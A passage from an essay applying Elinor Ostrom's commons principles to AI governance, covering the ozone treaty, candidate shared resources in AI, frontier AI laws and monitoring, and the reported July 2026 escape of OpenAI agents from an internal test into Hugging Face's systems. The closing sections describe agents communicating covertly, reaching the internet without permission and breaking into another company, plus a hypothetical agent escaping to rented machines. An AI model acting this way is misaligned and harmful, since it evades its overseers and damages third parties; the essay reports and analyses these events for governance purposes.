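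Ostrom was therefore right that waiting would have been worse and that action below the global level could achieve something. Such action has not been enough so far, though she never claimed it would be.

### Why ozone went better

Ozone depletion and climate change both involve industrial gases that accumulate in the atmosphere and threaten later generations, but the two problems differ greatly. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) concludes that the Montreal Protocol offers lessons for climate policy "but not a role model".

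Relatively few companies in the United States and Europe made most CFCs. They were easy to find and regulate but also well placed to resist, as DuPont did at first. Greenhouse gases come from almost every vehicle, farm and power station, and from whole national economies that depend on coal and oil.

DuPont changed sides after its research produced substitutes for CFCs. The substitutes cost more, so customers had little reason to buy them unless governments banned CFCs. A strict treaty would give DuPont a market that it expected to dominate at first. Better substitutes made a ban acceptable, while the prospect of a ban made the research worth funding. Makers of solar panels also gain from climate policy, but coal and oil companies cannot replace their main product so easily.

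The ozone treaty also had trade restrictions and payments, so even a country that cared little about ozone had reasons to join. The Paris Agreement has climate finance but no comparable penalty for staying out or leaving. The European Union now charges for the carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel and cement. This charge is similar in principle to the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, but it applies only to goods sold in the EU.

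These advantages came together, so it is impossible to tell from a single success which of them was essential. A treaty like the Montreal Protocol might have failed without substitutes. Good substitutes now exist for many uses of fossil fuels, but there is still no climate treaty that penalises those who refuse them.

### What the treaty did and what others did

Some countries restricted CFCs before there was a treaty, which helps to separate the effect of national action from that of the treaty. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and several other countries took similar steps. World production dipped, then rose again as other uses grew. Epstein and colleagues describe the period up to 1988 as open access, because national rules could not stop production from growing elsewhere. Production fell rapidly only after the treaty took effect.

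Independent bodies did much to make the treaty possible and to check compliance with it. University chemists identified the danger. Campaign groups from the United States, Europe and developing countries had pressed their own governments for years with little result, but succeeded after they met in London and agreed on one proposal. Later, scientists and investigators outside the treaty's reporting system found the missing CFC-11. The treaty provided a common limit, a penalty for staying out and money for those who could not afford to comply, which the independent bodies could not provide themselves.

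In climate policy, global agreements and action below the global level are harder to tell apart. Ostrom presented the European trading scheme as an example of action below the global level, but the European Union created it to meet its Kyoto Protocol target at a lower cost. California acted without any such obligation. Local efforts tested methods and lowered the price of clean technology, but they could not make a large emitter stay in an agreement.

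### Dangers without local benefits

Suppose a laboratory can make the world safer by giving up a profitable but dangerous experiment. As in the example of the city's buses, the laboratory loses 10 and the world gains 20, of which the laboratory receives 0.02. But the laboratory gets no fuel savings or cleaner air to offset its loss, so Ostrom's main reason to expect voluntary action does not apply.

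Such a danger may lack other features that helped with ozone and climate. There may be no substitute that companies can sell at a profit, and so no equivalent of DuPont or the solar industry to argue for stricter rules. A careful laboratory may have nothing visible to show for its restraint, whereas a city can advertise its cleaner air and others can copy what it did. Because the atmosphere mixes CFCs from everywhere, a monitoring station in one country can detect cheating in another, but a dangerous experiment may leave no such trace until it goes wrong.

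Cutting CFCs also brought few immediate local benefits, especially to poor countries, but the ozone treaty's trade ban and Fund gave countries their own reasons to cooperate. The treaty is therefore a better model for this kind of danger than a network of cities, provided that governments can identify the people who create the danger and withhold something they need.

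## What, if anything, is the shared resource in AI

People who call AI a commons agree much less about what the shared resource is than the governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which knew they were protecting the ozone layer. In February 2026 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told a summit in New Delhi that he wanted to turn AI into a "global common good". The Indian Express' *AI should be global commons. PM Modi's MANAV can lead the way* (2026), an opinion article, linked his proposal to Ostrom and listed data, computing power and models as things that nations could share. For other writers, the shared resource is safety from those models. The difference matters because the kind of resource affects what its governance must do, such as limiting catches in a fishery or funding medical research.

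*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) reviews the literature on collective action problems in AI and finds that little of it draws on the social science of collective action. It distinguishes cases in which each party's interest matches the group's from cases in which it does not. Two companies choosing a common technical format both gain by agreeing, but two companies racing to release a product may each gain by skipping a safety test, even if both would prefer that neither did. How hard cooperation is also depends on whether the good is excludable and rivalrous, the two properties that separate the Ostroms' four types of goods, and on whether success takes one actor or many.

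The table classifies the main candidates by those two properties. One candidate is a *public bad*, a harm that people cannot easily avoid and that does not lessen for one person when others suffer it too.

| Candidate | Does use leave less for others? | Is it hard to keep people out? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and images on the open web | No, but upkeep takes labour | Usually, though owners are adding restrictions | Public good |
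| Time of open-source maintainers | Yes | Yes, if the project is to stay open | Common-pool resource |
| Compute and electricity | Yes | No | Private good |
| Public trust in AI | Only when somebody abuses it | Yes | Partly a common-pool resource |
| Safety knowledge | No | Yes, once somebody publishes it | Public good |
| Exposure to a catastrophe | No | Yes | Public bad |
| An agreed limit on total risk | Yes | Depends on enforcement | Common-pool resource |

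### Data and the open web

Copying a website to train a model does not use the website up. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, therefore sees the danger as enclosure rather than overuse. Between about 1600 and 1800, wealthy landowners enclosed England's common pastures by fencing them off and becoming their legal owners. On this account, enclosure destroyed the common pastures, not overgrazing. Williams argues that AI now makes it possible to enclose what people have written. Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel calculated that training material would be the largest cost of a major model if companies had to pay for all of it. So far the payments amount to a few billion dollars at most, mainly a settlement of about $1.5 billion between Anthropic and book authors.

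The comparison is imperfect because a fence kept villagers off the land, while a copied website is still open to its readers. The argument that AI threatens future writing is more convincing. Suppose volunteers run a forum that answers questions about plumbing. If readers get those answers from a chatbot, fewer of them will visit the forum and stay to help others, so it will keep its old answers but gain fewer new ones.

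Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that data is a commons because it needs upkeep. He divides AI into five layers (data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and claims that each is subtractable in some way that matters for governance. Copying a dataset does not shrink it, but cleaning, documenting and hosting it all take labour, and openly licensed data is becoming scarcer as rights-holders restrict its use. He takes this argument from a 2007 book on knowledge that Ostrom edited with Charlotte Hess.

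He is right that open data needs upkeep, but his test is too broad. Weather forecasts also take labour and equipment, so the test would make them a commons, along with nearly every other public good. It is more accurate to call open data a public good that people may stop supplying.

A limit on how many people may read a web page would therefore achieve nothing. Contributors need a reason to keep contributing, such as payment or a say in how others use their work. In a data cooperative the members own the collection, and in a data trust a trustee manages it on behalf of the people it concerns. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust for training data. These collections have members and rules, so Ostrom's principles suit them much better than they suit the web as a whole.

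### Open-source software and its maintainers

Open-source software is code that anyone may use, change and pass on. Using it does not wear it out, but each project depends on maintainers, who check proposed changes and decide which to accept. Williams points out that all successful open-source projects need some screening like this, because some participants do more harm than good. AI tools have made it easy to produce contributions that look plausible, and Williams warns that "slop spam" can undermine the communities that do the screening.

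Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week to review proposed changes and spends half an hour on each, which is enough time for 20. If AI tools bring in another 60 worthless proposals and each takes ten minutes to reject, the rejections alone fill the ten hours. The project could refuse all proposals from strangers, but it would lose the good contributors too. The maintainer's time is therefore a common-pool resource in the strict sense, and it resembles an irrigation canal more closely than the other candidates do.

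Ostrom's principles apply to shared software with little change. A project can let newcomers start with small fixes, warn those who send junk and block them if they persist. Some projects also use a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, which prevents a company from taking the code private. Garrido-Merchán rated how far AI institutions have developed each of the eight principles in each layer, and found graduated sanctions among the weakest. He calls the ratings a map rather than a measurement, since they are his own reading of the literature. Communities that maintain shared tools can do little about companies that use the tools heavily and contribute nothing, short of shutting those companies out.

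### Compute and electricity

Compute is a private good, because a chip that is training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time, and its owner decides who may use it. Garrido-Merchán still includes compute among his layers and is concerned that only a few companies and states can afford enough of it, but a good can be scarce and very unequally distributed without being a commons.

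Governments can choose to share computing power. The United States' National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC programme give researchers access to publicly funded machines, though users have little say in how the programmes run. Without such access, a cooperative could own its data and publish its model but still depend on a few large companies for chips. Garrido-Merchán warns of "openwashing", in which a company publishes a model but keeps its training data secret and has computing power that nobody else can match. Others can use the model but cannot reproduce it or fully check it.

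Electricity is also a private good, because suppliers meter it and can cut off customers who do not pay. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expects about 945 by 2030. Demand on that scale can strain a local grid. Cooling water is closer to Ostrom's cases. If a data centre and the surrounding farms pump from the same aquifer, they face the problem she studied in California in the 1960s, and her principles apply directly. But settling their dispute over water would do nothing about the dangers of the models.

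### Public trust

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, damaging public confidence in the whole American nuclear industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could likewise devastate its industry. Each developer is tempted to save money on safety because its competitors would suffer most of the loss of public confidence.

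It is hard to exclude any company from the benefits of public trust in AI, since even a new one gains from it. Trust is only partly subtractable, because millions of people can rely on AI without reducing anyone's confidence in it, while one disaster could destroy a great deal of that confidence. The companies themselves would suffer from the loss, as Ostrom's irrigators did when they neglected a dam, so they have a reason to police one another. The insurance paper argues that a mandate could raise their profits as well as public welfare.

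However, the companies' interest in trust differs from the public's interest in safety. Companies can protect trust by preventing accidents or by concealing them, and people are better off distrusting a dangerous product. Monitors who answer only to the industry would have a reason to withhold bad news, so an industry scheme needs monitors who also answer to the public.

### Safety knowledge

In September 2024, scientists meeting in Venice issued a statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, saying that the global nature of the risks makes it necessary to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this claim in detail. Safety work needs researchers, money and computing power, which are all rivalrous and excludable, but the knowledge it produces often is not. If one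 company finds a reliable way to tell when a model is lying and publishes it, every other company can use the method without making it less useful to the rest.

AI safety research poses the same problem as a well that every herder would use but none wants to dig. Limiting its use would be pointless because the aim is wider use, so the remedy is to fund more research and share the results. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint international project with its own researchers, large amounts of compute and access to the leading models. Companies may also share some findings voluntarily. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that some safety advances give little competitive advantage, and that Boeing and Airbus already cooperate on aviation safety.

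Other findings are harder to share because they also make models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues count testing procedures, incident plans and shutdown mechanisms among the work that can be separated from capabilities. But research on making models reliable, or on supervising models more capable than their supervisors, often improves the product too. A company or government that expects such a gain may keep the method secret, which makes the method a club good.

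"AI safety" also covers more than knowledge. Only one team has to find a new way to prove that a program behaves correctly, but protection from a dangerous model depends on the least careful developer. Even the best method gives no protection against a company that declines to use it. Blomquist and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating resources on technical breakthroughs and building basic monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI.

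They also acknowledge that the phrase "global public good" could weaken the accountability of the few companies and states that create most of the danger. This is a serious drawback. A clean river is also a public good, but when a factory poisons one, the usual response is to make the factory stop, not to ask everyone downstream to help pay. Public funding suits safety research, but careless development calls for rules that bind the developer.

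### The risk that the world will tolerate

The last candidate is closest to what Stern called a risk commons. Each risky AI project, like each extra virus laboratory, uses up part of the total risk the world will accept. Suppose governments agreed on a limit, similar to a catch limit in a fishery, of a 1% chance of catastrophe a year from all developers together. Four developers with a risk of 0.2% each would leave about 0.2% for a fifth. If the fifth planned a project with a 0.5% risk, it would have to make the project safer or persuade the others to cut back.

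Without the agreement, the fifth developer would go ahead and the total would rise to about 1.3%. Nothing would run out, and there might be no sign that the world had exceeded the level it was willing to accept. The exposure is a public bad and becomes a common-pool resource only after somebody sets a limit and can enforce it.

No one can count probabilities the way a Törbel official counted cows, so a regulator would have to limit proxies for the risk, such as the compute a developer uses or the dangerous abilities that tests find in a model. It helps that compute is a private good. Chips can be counted, few companies make them, and their owners can refuse to supply a developer who breaks the rules. Compute could therefore provide the boundary that the shared risk lacks, but only while dangerous systems need large amounts of it.

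*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) warns of a related "tragedy of the commons", in which ungoverned AI threatens humanity's collective capacity to adapt to rapid change. Part of that capacity is subtractable in the ordinary sense, because a regulator's staff who spend a month examining one new system cannot spend it on another. If several companies release powerful systems at once, they can overwhelm those staff.

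### The contest between the United States, China and the EU

*In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2025 article in Global Public Policy and Governance, classifies global AI governance itself as a common good. According to a summary of the article by OwnYourAI, an AI consultancy, influence over AI is non-excludable because the United States, China and the European Union can each try to shape AI worldwide. It is also rivalrous because if one of them dominates, the others cannot.

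According to the summary, the article recommends several linked but independent bodies instead of one central authority. Its other proposals follow Ostrom's principles and research on large-scale cooperation:

- *Boundaries and incentives*: define who may take part, and draw in the three powers by concentrating on challenges they share.
- *Fit and participation*: allow for differences between cultures, and let members change the rules together as the technology develops.
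- *Enforcement*: agree on monitoring, graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes.
- *Support*: have international organisations supply trustworthy information and build trust.

The proposals are reasonable, but classifying dominance as a shared resource is a weak basis for them. A fisher who holds back leaves fish that can breed, so everyone may catch more next year. If China holds back in a contest for dominance, the United States gains what China gives up. Dominance is rivalrous, like first place in a race, and restraint doesn't create more of it. The danger to all three powers is a better reason for them to cooperate, because restraint can reduce it.

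De Neufville and Baum argue that an AI race could bring useful systems sooner, but becomes dangerous when the wish to be first conflicts with the general interest in safety. They consider three kinds of remedy: government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by communities. In his summary of the primer, de Neufville writes that none of the three can solve every problem and that a mixture may do better. The differences between the candidates for the shared resource support this conclusion. Markets can allocate chips and programmers can govern their own projects, but neither approach offers much protection to outsiders who would suffer from a catastrophe.

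### The case against the analogy

The main objection to applying Ostrom's work to dangerous AI has three premises:

1. Ostrom's users shared a resource that they depended on and wanted to keep. AI developers create the very thing that needs governing.
2. The users suffered most of the damage when they governed badly. Much of the damage from AI would fall on outsiders.
3. Pastures and fisheries usually decline gradually. A catastrophe from AI might come once, with no earlier loss to learn from.

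If all three are true, developers lack the villagers' reasons for restraint and their opportunities to learn. Ostrom's cases would then give no grounds for expecting developers to govern themselves.

Ostrom's principles can apply to a resource that its users created. The Philippine irrigators built their own dam, and programmers write the code they share. But both groups wanted to preserve what they had made, while the danger from an AI system is a by-product that its developer does not want to maintain. The fact that developers create this danger therefore matters mainly because of who suffers from it.

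A model by LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, helps to show how much this matters. They studied why researchers might follow or ignore ethical guidelines for AI, of which an earlier survey had found 84 sets. Each player starts with an endowment *b* and may give up a fraction *c* of it to cooperate. If too few players in a group cooperate, then with probability *r* everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of the endowment. A selfish player whose contribution would tip the group into success gains from cooperating only if

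*r* × *m* > *c*

Suppose each player has 100, cooperation costs 10, and failure brings a 50% chance of losing 80. The expected loss is 40, so a player whose contribution is decisive will pay the 10. If the group already has enough cooperators, or would fall short even with one more, paying gains the player nothing. Now suppose that nine-tenths of the harm falls on outsiders. Each player then risks losing only 8, so the expected loss drops to 4 and even a decisive player will not pay.

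In the simulations, cooperation was more likely in small groups, when it cost little, and when players thought failure was risky. Frontier AI has few developers, which should help, but holding back a profitable system can be very expensive. Cooperation in the model also depends on perceived risk, so developers who sincerely think their systems are safe will not cooperate to avoid a disaster, even one that would kill them too. These results come from a simulated population of 100 and don't measure how real companies behave, but they support the second premise, which is the hardest of the three to answer.

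The premise about a single catastrophe applies to only some harms. Blomquist and colleagues count biased decisions and privacy violations among AI safety problems. These recur, so people can notice them, complain and change the rules. With a catastrophe, developers and regulators would have to learn from near misses and tests, and they might not get enough of either.

### How much of the analogy survives

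Defenders reply that the principles concern rules among people who depend on one another's conduct, so the good itself need not closely resemble a pasture. *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021), for example, turns the principles into questions for groups that share data. The boundary principle becomes a question of whether the group has a clear purpose and knows whom the data is for, and monitoring covers the data's quality as well as its users. Researchers also found the principles useful for explaining the ozone treaty, although they classed protection of the ozone layer as a public good.

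The Indian Express article goes further and credits Ostrom with the insight that governance design matters more than the nature of the resource. This overstates her view, because one of her principles is that rules must fit local conditions, including the resource. The study of 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems found that the importance of several principles depended on the type of resource.

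The reply justifies using Ostrom's principles as a list of tasks. Any group that wants to limit a shared danger has to decide who belongs, check what members do, respond to breaches and settle disputes, whether or not the danger is a common-pool resource. But the reply does not justify expecting users to carry out these tasks themselves. Ostrom's evidence that users will do so came from people who would go hungry or lose income if their canal or pasture failed.

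Most of the analogy holds for maintainers' time, pooled data and local water, whose users are in a similar position. It holds partly for public trust, which companies have their own reasons to protect. Safety research mainly needs funding, and compute needs ordinary property rules and some public provision. The list of tasks is still useful for catastrophic risk, but developers cannot be the only ones writing the rules. The people exposed to the danger, or governments that answer to them, would have to set the limit, and developers could then help work out how to stay within it.

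## The eight principles applied to frontier AI

Developers no longer write all the rules for frontier AI. By late 2026 the European Union and California had laws in force, government institutes were testing models, and the United Nations had set up a scientific panel. Ostrom's principles help show which governance tasks somebody has taken on and which nobody has.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) restates the eight principles as rules for institutions that use AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals with some independence. Its boundaries separate what the AI may decide from what people decide, and its graduated sanctions range from a mild correction of the system to shutting it down. The paper adds three principles: the people concerned should be able to understand the system, somebody should check that it serves the institution's aims rather than a narrow target, and the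 institution should test new abilities under controlled conditions. These rules are sensible, but they mostly govern AI inside an organisation. Finding out who can make a developer adopt them requires applying the principles to companies and governments.

### Boundaries

With clear boundaries, every developer would know whether the rules cover it. Lawmakers have mostly based these boundaries on training compute, which a company can measure before anyone knows what a model can do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The EU's AI Act presumes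 that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. First, better methods can reduce the compute needed to reach the same abilities. If they cut it to a quarter each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year, and a developer could then match it without coming under California's law. Second, as computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed the threshold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that thresholds will eventually cover small firms that cannot afford to comply. He would regulate frontier companies instead of models, so the rules would cover everything those companies build, including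 models they keep for their own use.

Open-weight models are harder to contain because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can download and run a copy. A government can still regulate the developer, but nobody can recall the copies. Ball notes that the developer often cannot monitor how people use such a model, and users can frequently remove its safeguards with little compute. He nevertheless judged in 2025 that the benefits of the leading open models probably outweighed the added risk. That balance could change as the models improve, and a boundary that depends on withholding a model has to be in place before its release.

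### Fit and participation

Under the principle of fit, rules should apply where the danger arises. Many AI rules apply when a company releases a product, by which time it may have been using the model internally for months. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, counts these internal systems among the least governed, even though they are often a company's most capable. The AI Act puts some duties on developers before release, but Mehta concludes that it largely leaves out tools that a company never intends to sell. California goes a little further by requiring its largest developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in using models internally.

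Participation in making the rules is very uneven. Elected legislators wrote the laws in Europe and California, and company staff write the companies' own safety policies. A farmer in Peru would suffer in a global catastrophe but cannot vote for those legislators and has no seat on a company's board.

The UN gives every government a place in the discussion but no means of control. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first two meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue cannot make binding decisions. The ozone treaty's expert panels had more influence because they advised governments that could vote to tighten a binding limit.

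The EU has a separate scientific panel, whose members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It is closer to the ozone model because it advises an office with legal powers. But the experts and officials answer to Europeans, so the Peruvian farmer has no say here either.

### Monitoring

Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States test frontier models, often before release. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of such institutes in 2024 to compare methods and run joint tests. The network does not include China and has no inspectors of its own.

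These institutes can find a danger without being able to do anything about it. Mehta points out that neither CAISI nor the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, can require companies to report AI incidents. CAISI has also focused more on standards and innovation since 2025. In Valencia, by contrast, a guard who caught a farmer stealing water could report it to a court that met every week.

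Monitors also need enough access to see what is going on. Mehta proposes to count the time that experts spend looking for a model's weaknesses as

*hours × independence × access*

where independence and access are each at most 1. He suggests an access score of 0.2 for a tester who can only send the model questions and 1 for a tester who can examine its inner workings. An independent tester who spends 1,000 hours sending questions therefore gets credit for 200. If the company's own team counts as half independent, it gets 500 for the same time with full access. An independent tester with full access gets the whole 1,000. The scores are placeholders, as Mehta acknowledges, but they show why a test by outsiders may reveal less than a test by insiders with a conflict of interest.

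Embedding outside evaluators in companies is one way to get both independence and access. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to a report that month by the news agency ANI. The pledges are an improvement on testing from outside the company. But a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, so the evaluators will meet Ostrom's standard only if they can report to somebody the company does not control.

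Few countries have a reliable way to report AI incidents and share near misses. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, or seven at most, had fairly stable arrangements for doing so. The true share could be higher, because the assessment may have missed confidential arrangements.

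### Graduated sanctions

The EU comes closest to a scale of penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

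The office began at the bottom of the scale, with two sets of binding information requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more orders to correct a problem than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

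California's penalties are much lighter. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish its safety documents, makes materially false statements about compliance or does not report an incident. That is at most 0.2% of any such developer's revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

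A small fine may embarrass an AI company, as it did an irrigator in Castellón, but it cannot undo a catastrophe. The power to halt a system before it does harm therefore matters more than the size of the fine, and among these laws only the EU's clearly provides that power.

### Conflict resolution

People harmed by an AI system need a quick and cheap way to pursue a dispute with its developer. In the EU, individuals can complain to the AI Office about AI systems, but not about a developer's duties for the underlying general-purpose model. A company that builds a product on another developer's model can complain about those duties, and a developer's own staff can report violations anonymously. None of these channels covers a company harmed by a model it has never used.

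Criminal law may not help either. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that American hacking law covers people who knowingly break into a computer. A developer whose agents broke in without instructions could say it did not intend the break-in.

There are even fewer ways to settle AI disputes between countries. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for the United States and China to communicate about AI incidents, Axios reported that month. If an American company's AI agents accidentally disabled a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, which might prevent retaliation. But nobody would have the authority to establish the facts, decide who should pay or order the company to change its tests.

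### The right to organise

AI companies have had plenty of freedom to make their own rules. Most leading developers publish safety policies that link certain dangerous abilities to stronger safeguards. California gives these policies some legal support, because large developers must publish one and can be penalised for lying about whether they comply. This is close to Ostrom's idea of a government that recognises rules it did not write.

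The companies can also weaken rules they wrote themselves. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Stern warns that higher authorities should restrict self-government when the people who make the rules can shift harm onto others, and that warning therefore applies to these companies.

Ball proposes a middle course in which governments would license several private bodies to inspect developers who volunteered. Those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The inspectors could also pass safety information between companies, which might break competition law if they shared it directly. Competition among inspectors might produce better methods, but it might also reward the least demanding inspectors, so governments would have to supervise them. The proposal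 would not bind developers who stayed out.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to Associated Press reports from that week. No law enforces the accord, so the main penalty for a company that breaks it is bad publicity.

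American states' freedom to make their own rules is less secure than the companies'. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order cannot repeal a state law, and California was still putting SB 53 into practice in November 2026. That month, Ziosi (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices would affect AI governance around the world. A single federal standard could prevent developers from playing one state off against another. But if the federal government removes state rules without replacing them, it leaves the companies to govern themselves.

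### Nested enterprises

Some of the layers already connect. In the EU, national authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models with advice from scientists. California requires large developers to explain how their safety policies use national and international standards, so a standard that experts set abroad can influence a company in San Francisco.

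The connections are weaker elsewhere. California's emergency office receives incident reports, but no federal body is required to receive or act on similar reports. The UN panel can describe a danger to every government but cannot trigger an inspection. A company's safety policy may specify when staff must stop a test without requiring them to notify the electricity supplier, cloud provider or foreign government that would have to deal with the consequences.

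### A paper on the coordination gap

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect what different organisations should do together when prevention fails. The policies specify when a company should strengthen its own safeguards, but Mengesha found no shared vocabulary for failures that spread from one field to another, no agreed escalation path, and no common knowledge of how the main organisations would react.

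Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and spreads to rented machines. The cloud provider plans to switch the machines off immediately, while the developer plans to keep them running so its engineers can trace the agent. Each plan makes sense alone, but they conflict, and neither organisation would find this out until the emergency.

Mengesha draws on three fields that prepare for such problems. Nuclear agencies use a common scale to describe accidents, health authorities have deadlines for reporting outbreaks to other countries, and American infrastructure operators have designated agencies that bring them together. These arrangements spare people from working out during a crisis whom to call and what the words mean, though they do not guarantee a good response.

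His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel writes a set of possible emergencies.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
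4. Participants practise together, and the panel revises the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

To discourage empty promises, participants could post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Regulators could also inspect companies with poor plans more often. The authority could avoid publishing sensitive details by sharing parts of the plans only with those who needed them.

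Companies have reasons to resist. Preparation costs money, most of the benefit goes to others, and a precise promise limits what managers can do later. Mengesha therefore expects companies to invest too little without outside pressure. He also cites climate experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which people stopped cooperating when they did not know where a dangerous threshold lay. If each developer is unsure how much risk is too much, knowing what the others will do could at least remove one source of doubt.

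Mengesha treats agreement among all countries as unrealistic for now and would start with national registries, bilateral agreements, or groups of companies. These would use compatible procedures so that they could join up later. This is a practical use of polycentric governance, but it is untested. Participants might file impressive plans that they cannot carry out, and a careless developer could refuse to take part.

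### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Four months after the paper appeared, AI agents at OpenAI escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|
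| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. The leaders handling it did not realise how agents had been communicating, and testing later resumed. |
| 11–12 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had detected and stopped an intrusion by an unknown AI system. |
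| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents and begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledged its involvement, having notified Hugging Face. |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full report, and two outside research groups published theirs. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before the company responsible did. It removed the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were involved. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. A boundary that would keep dangerous abilities from attackers can therefore also keep them from defenders, unless developers arrange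 access for defenders in advance.

The longest delay was inside OpenAI, where nearly eight weeks passed between the first observations in late May and the alert on 19 July. By comparison, OpenAI discovered the connection four days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals should have prompted an earlier response. By its own estimate, made with hindsight, its newest monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on those tests. A registry of emergency plans might have helped after the breach, but the earlier failure called for a more basic measure, a rule that staff who see agents breaking out must tell someone with the power to stop the test.

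After OpenAI found the connection, it communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to a spokesperson cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies did this before the AI Office could fine anyone for failing to report incidents.

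### Who investigated

OpenAI led the main investigation of its own conduct. OpenAI (2026) said that its board-level Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and that the security company CrowdStrike was helping check the findings. It also gave METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, a separate role in examining how the models had behaved. They published their own report, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone. But outsiders could examine internal records only because the company let them.

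Publicity put pressure on OpenAI to explain more. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes calls for more details from others in the industry, and OpenAI promised a technical report. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and sent Altman 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such questions can expose a failure but don't oblige the company to fix it.

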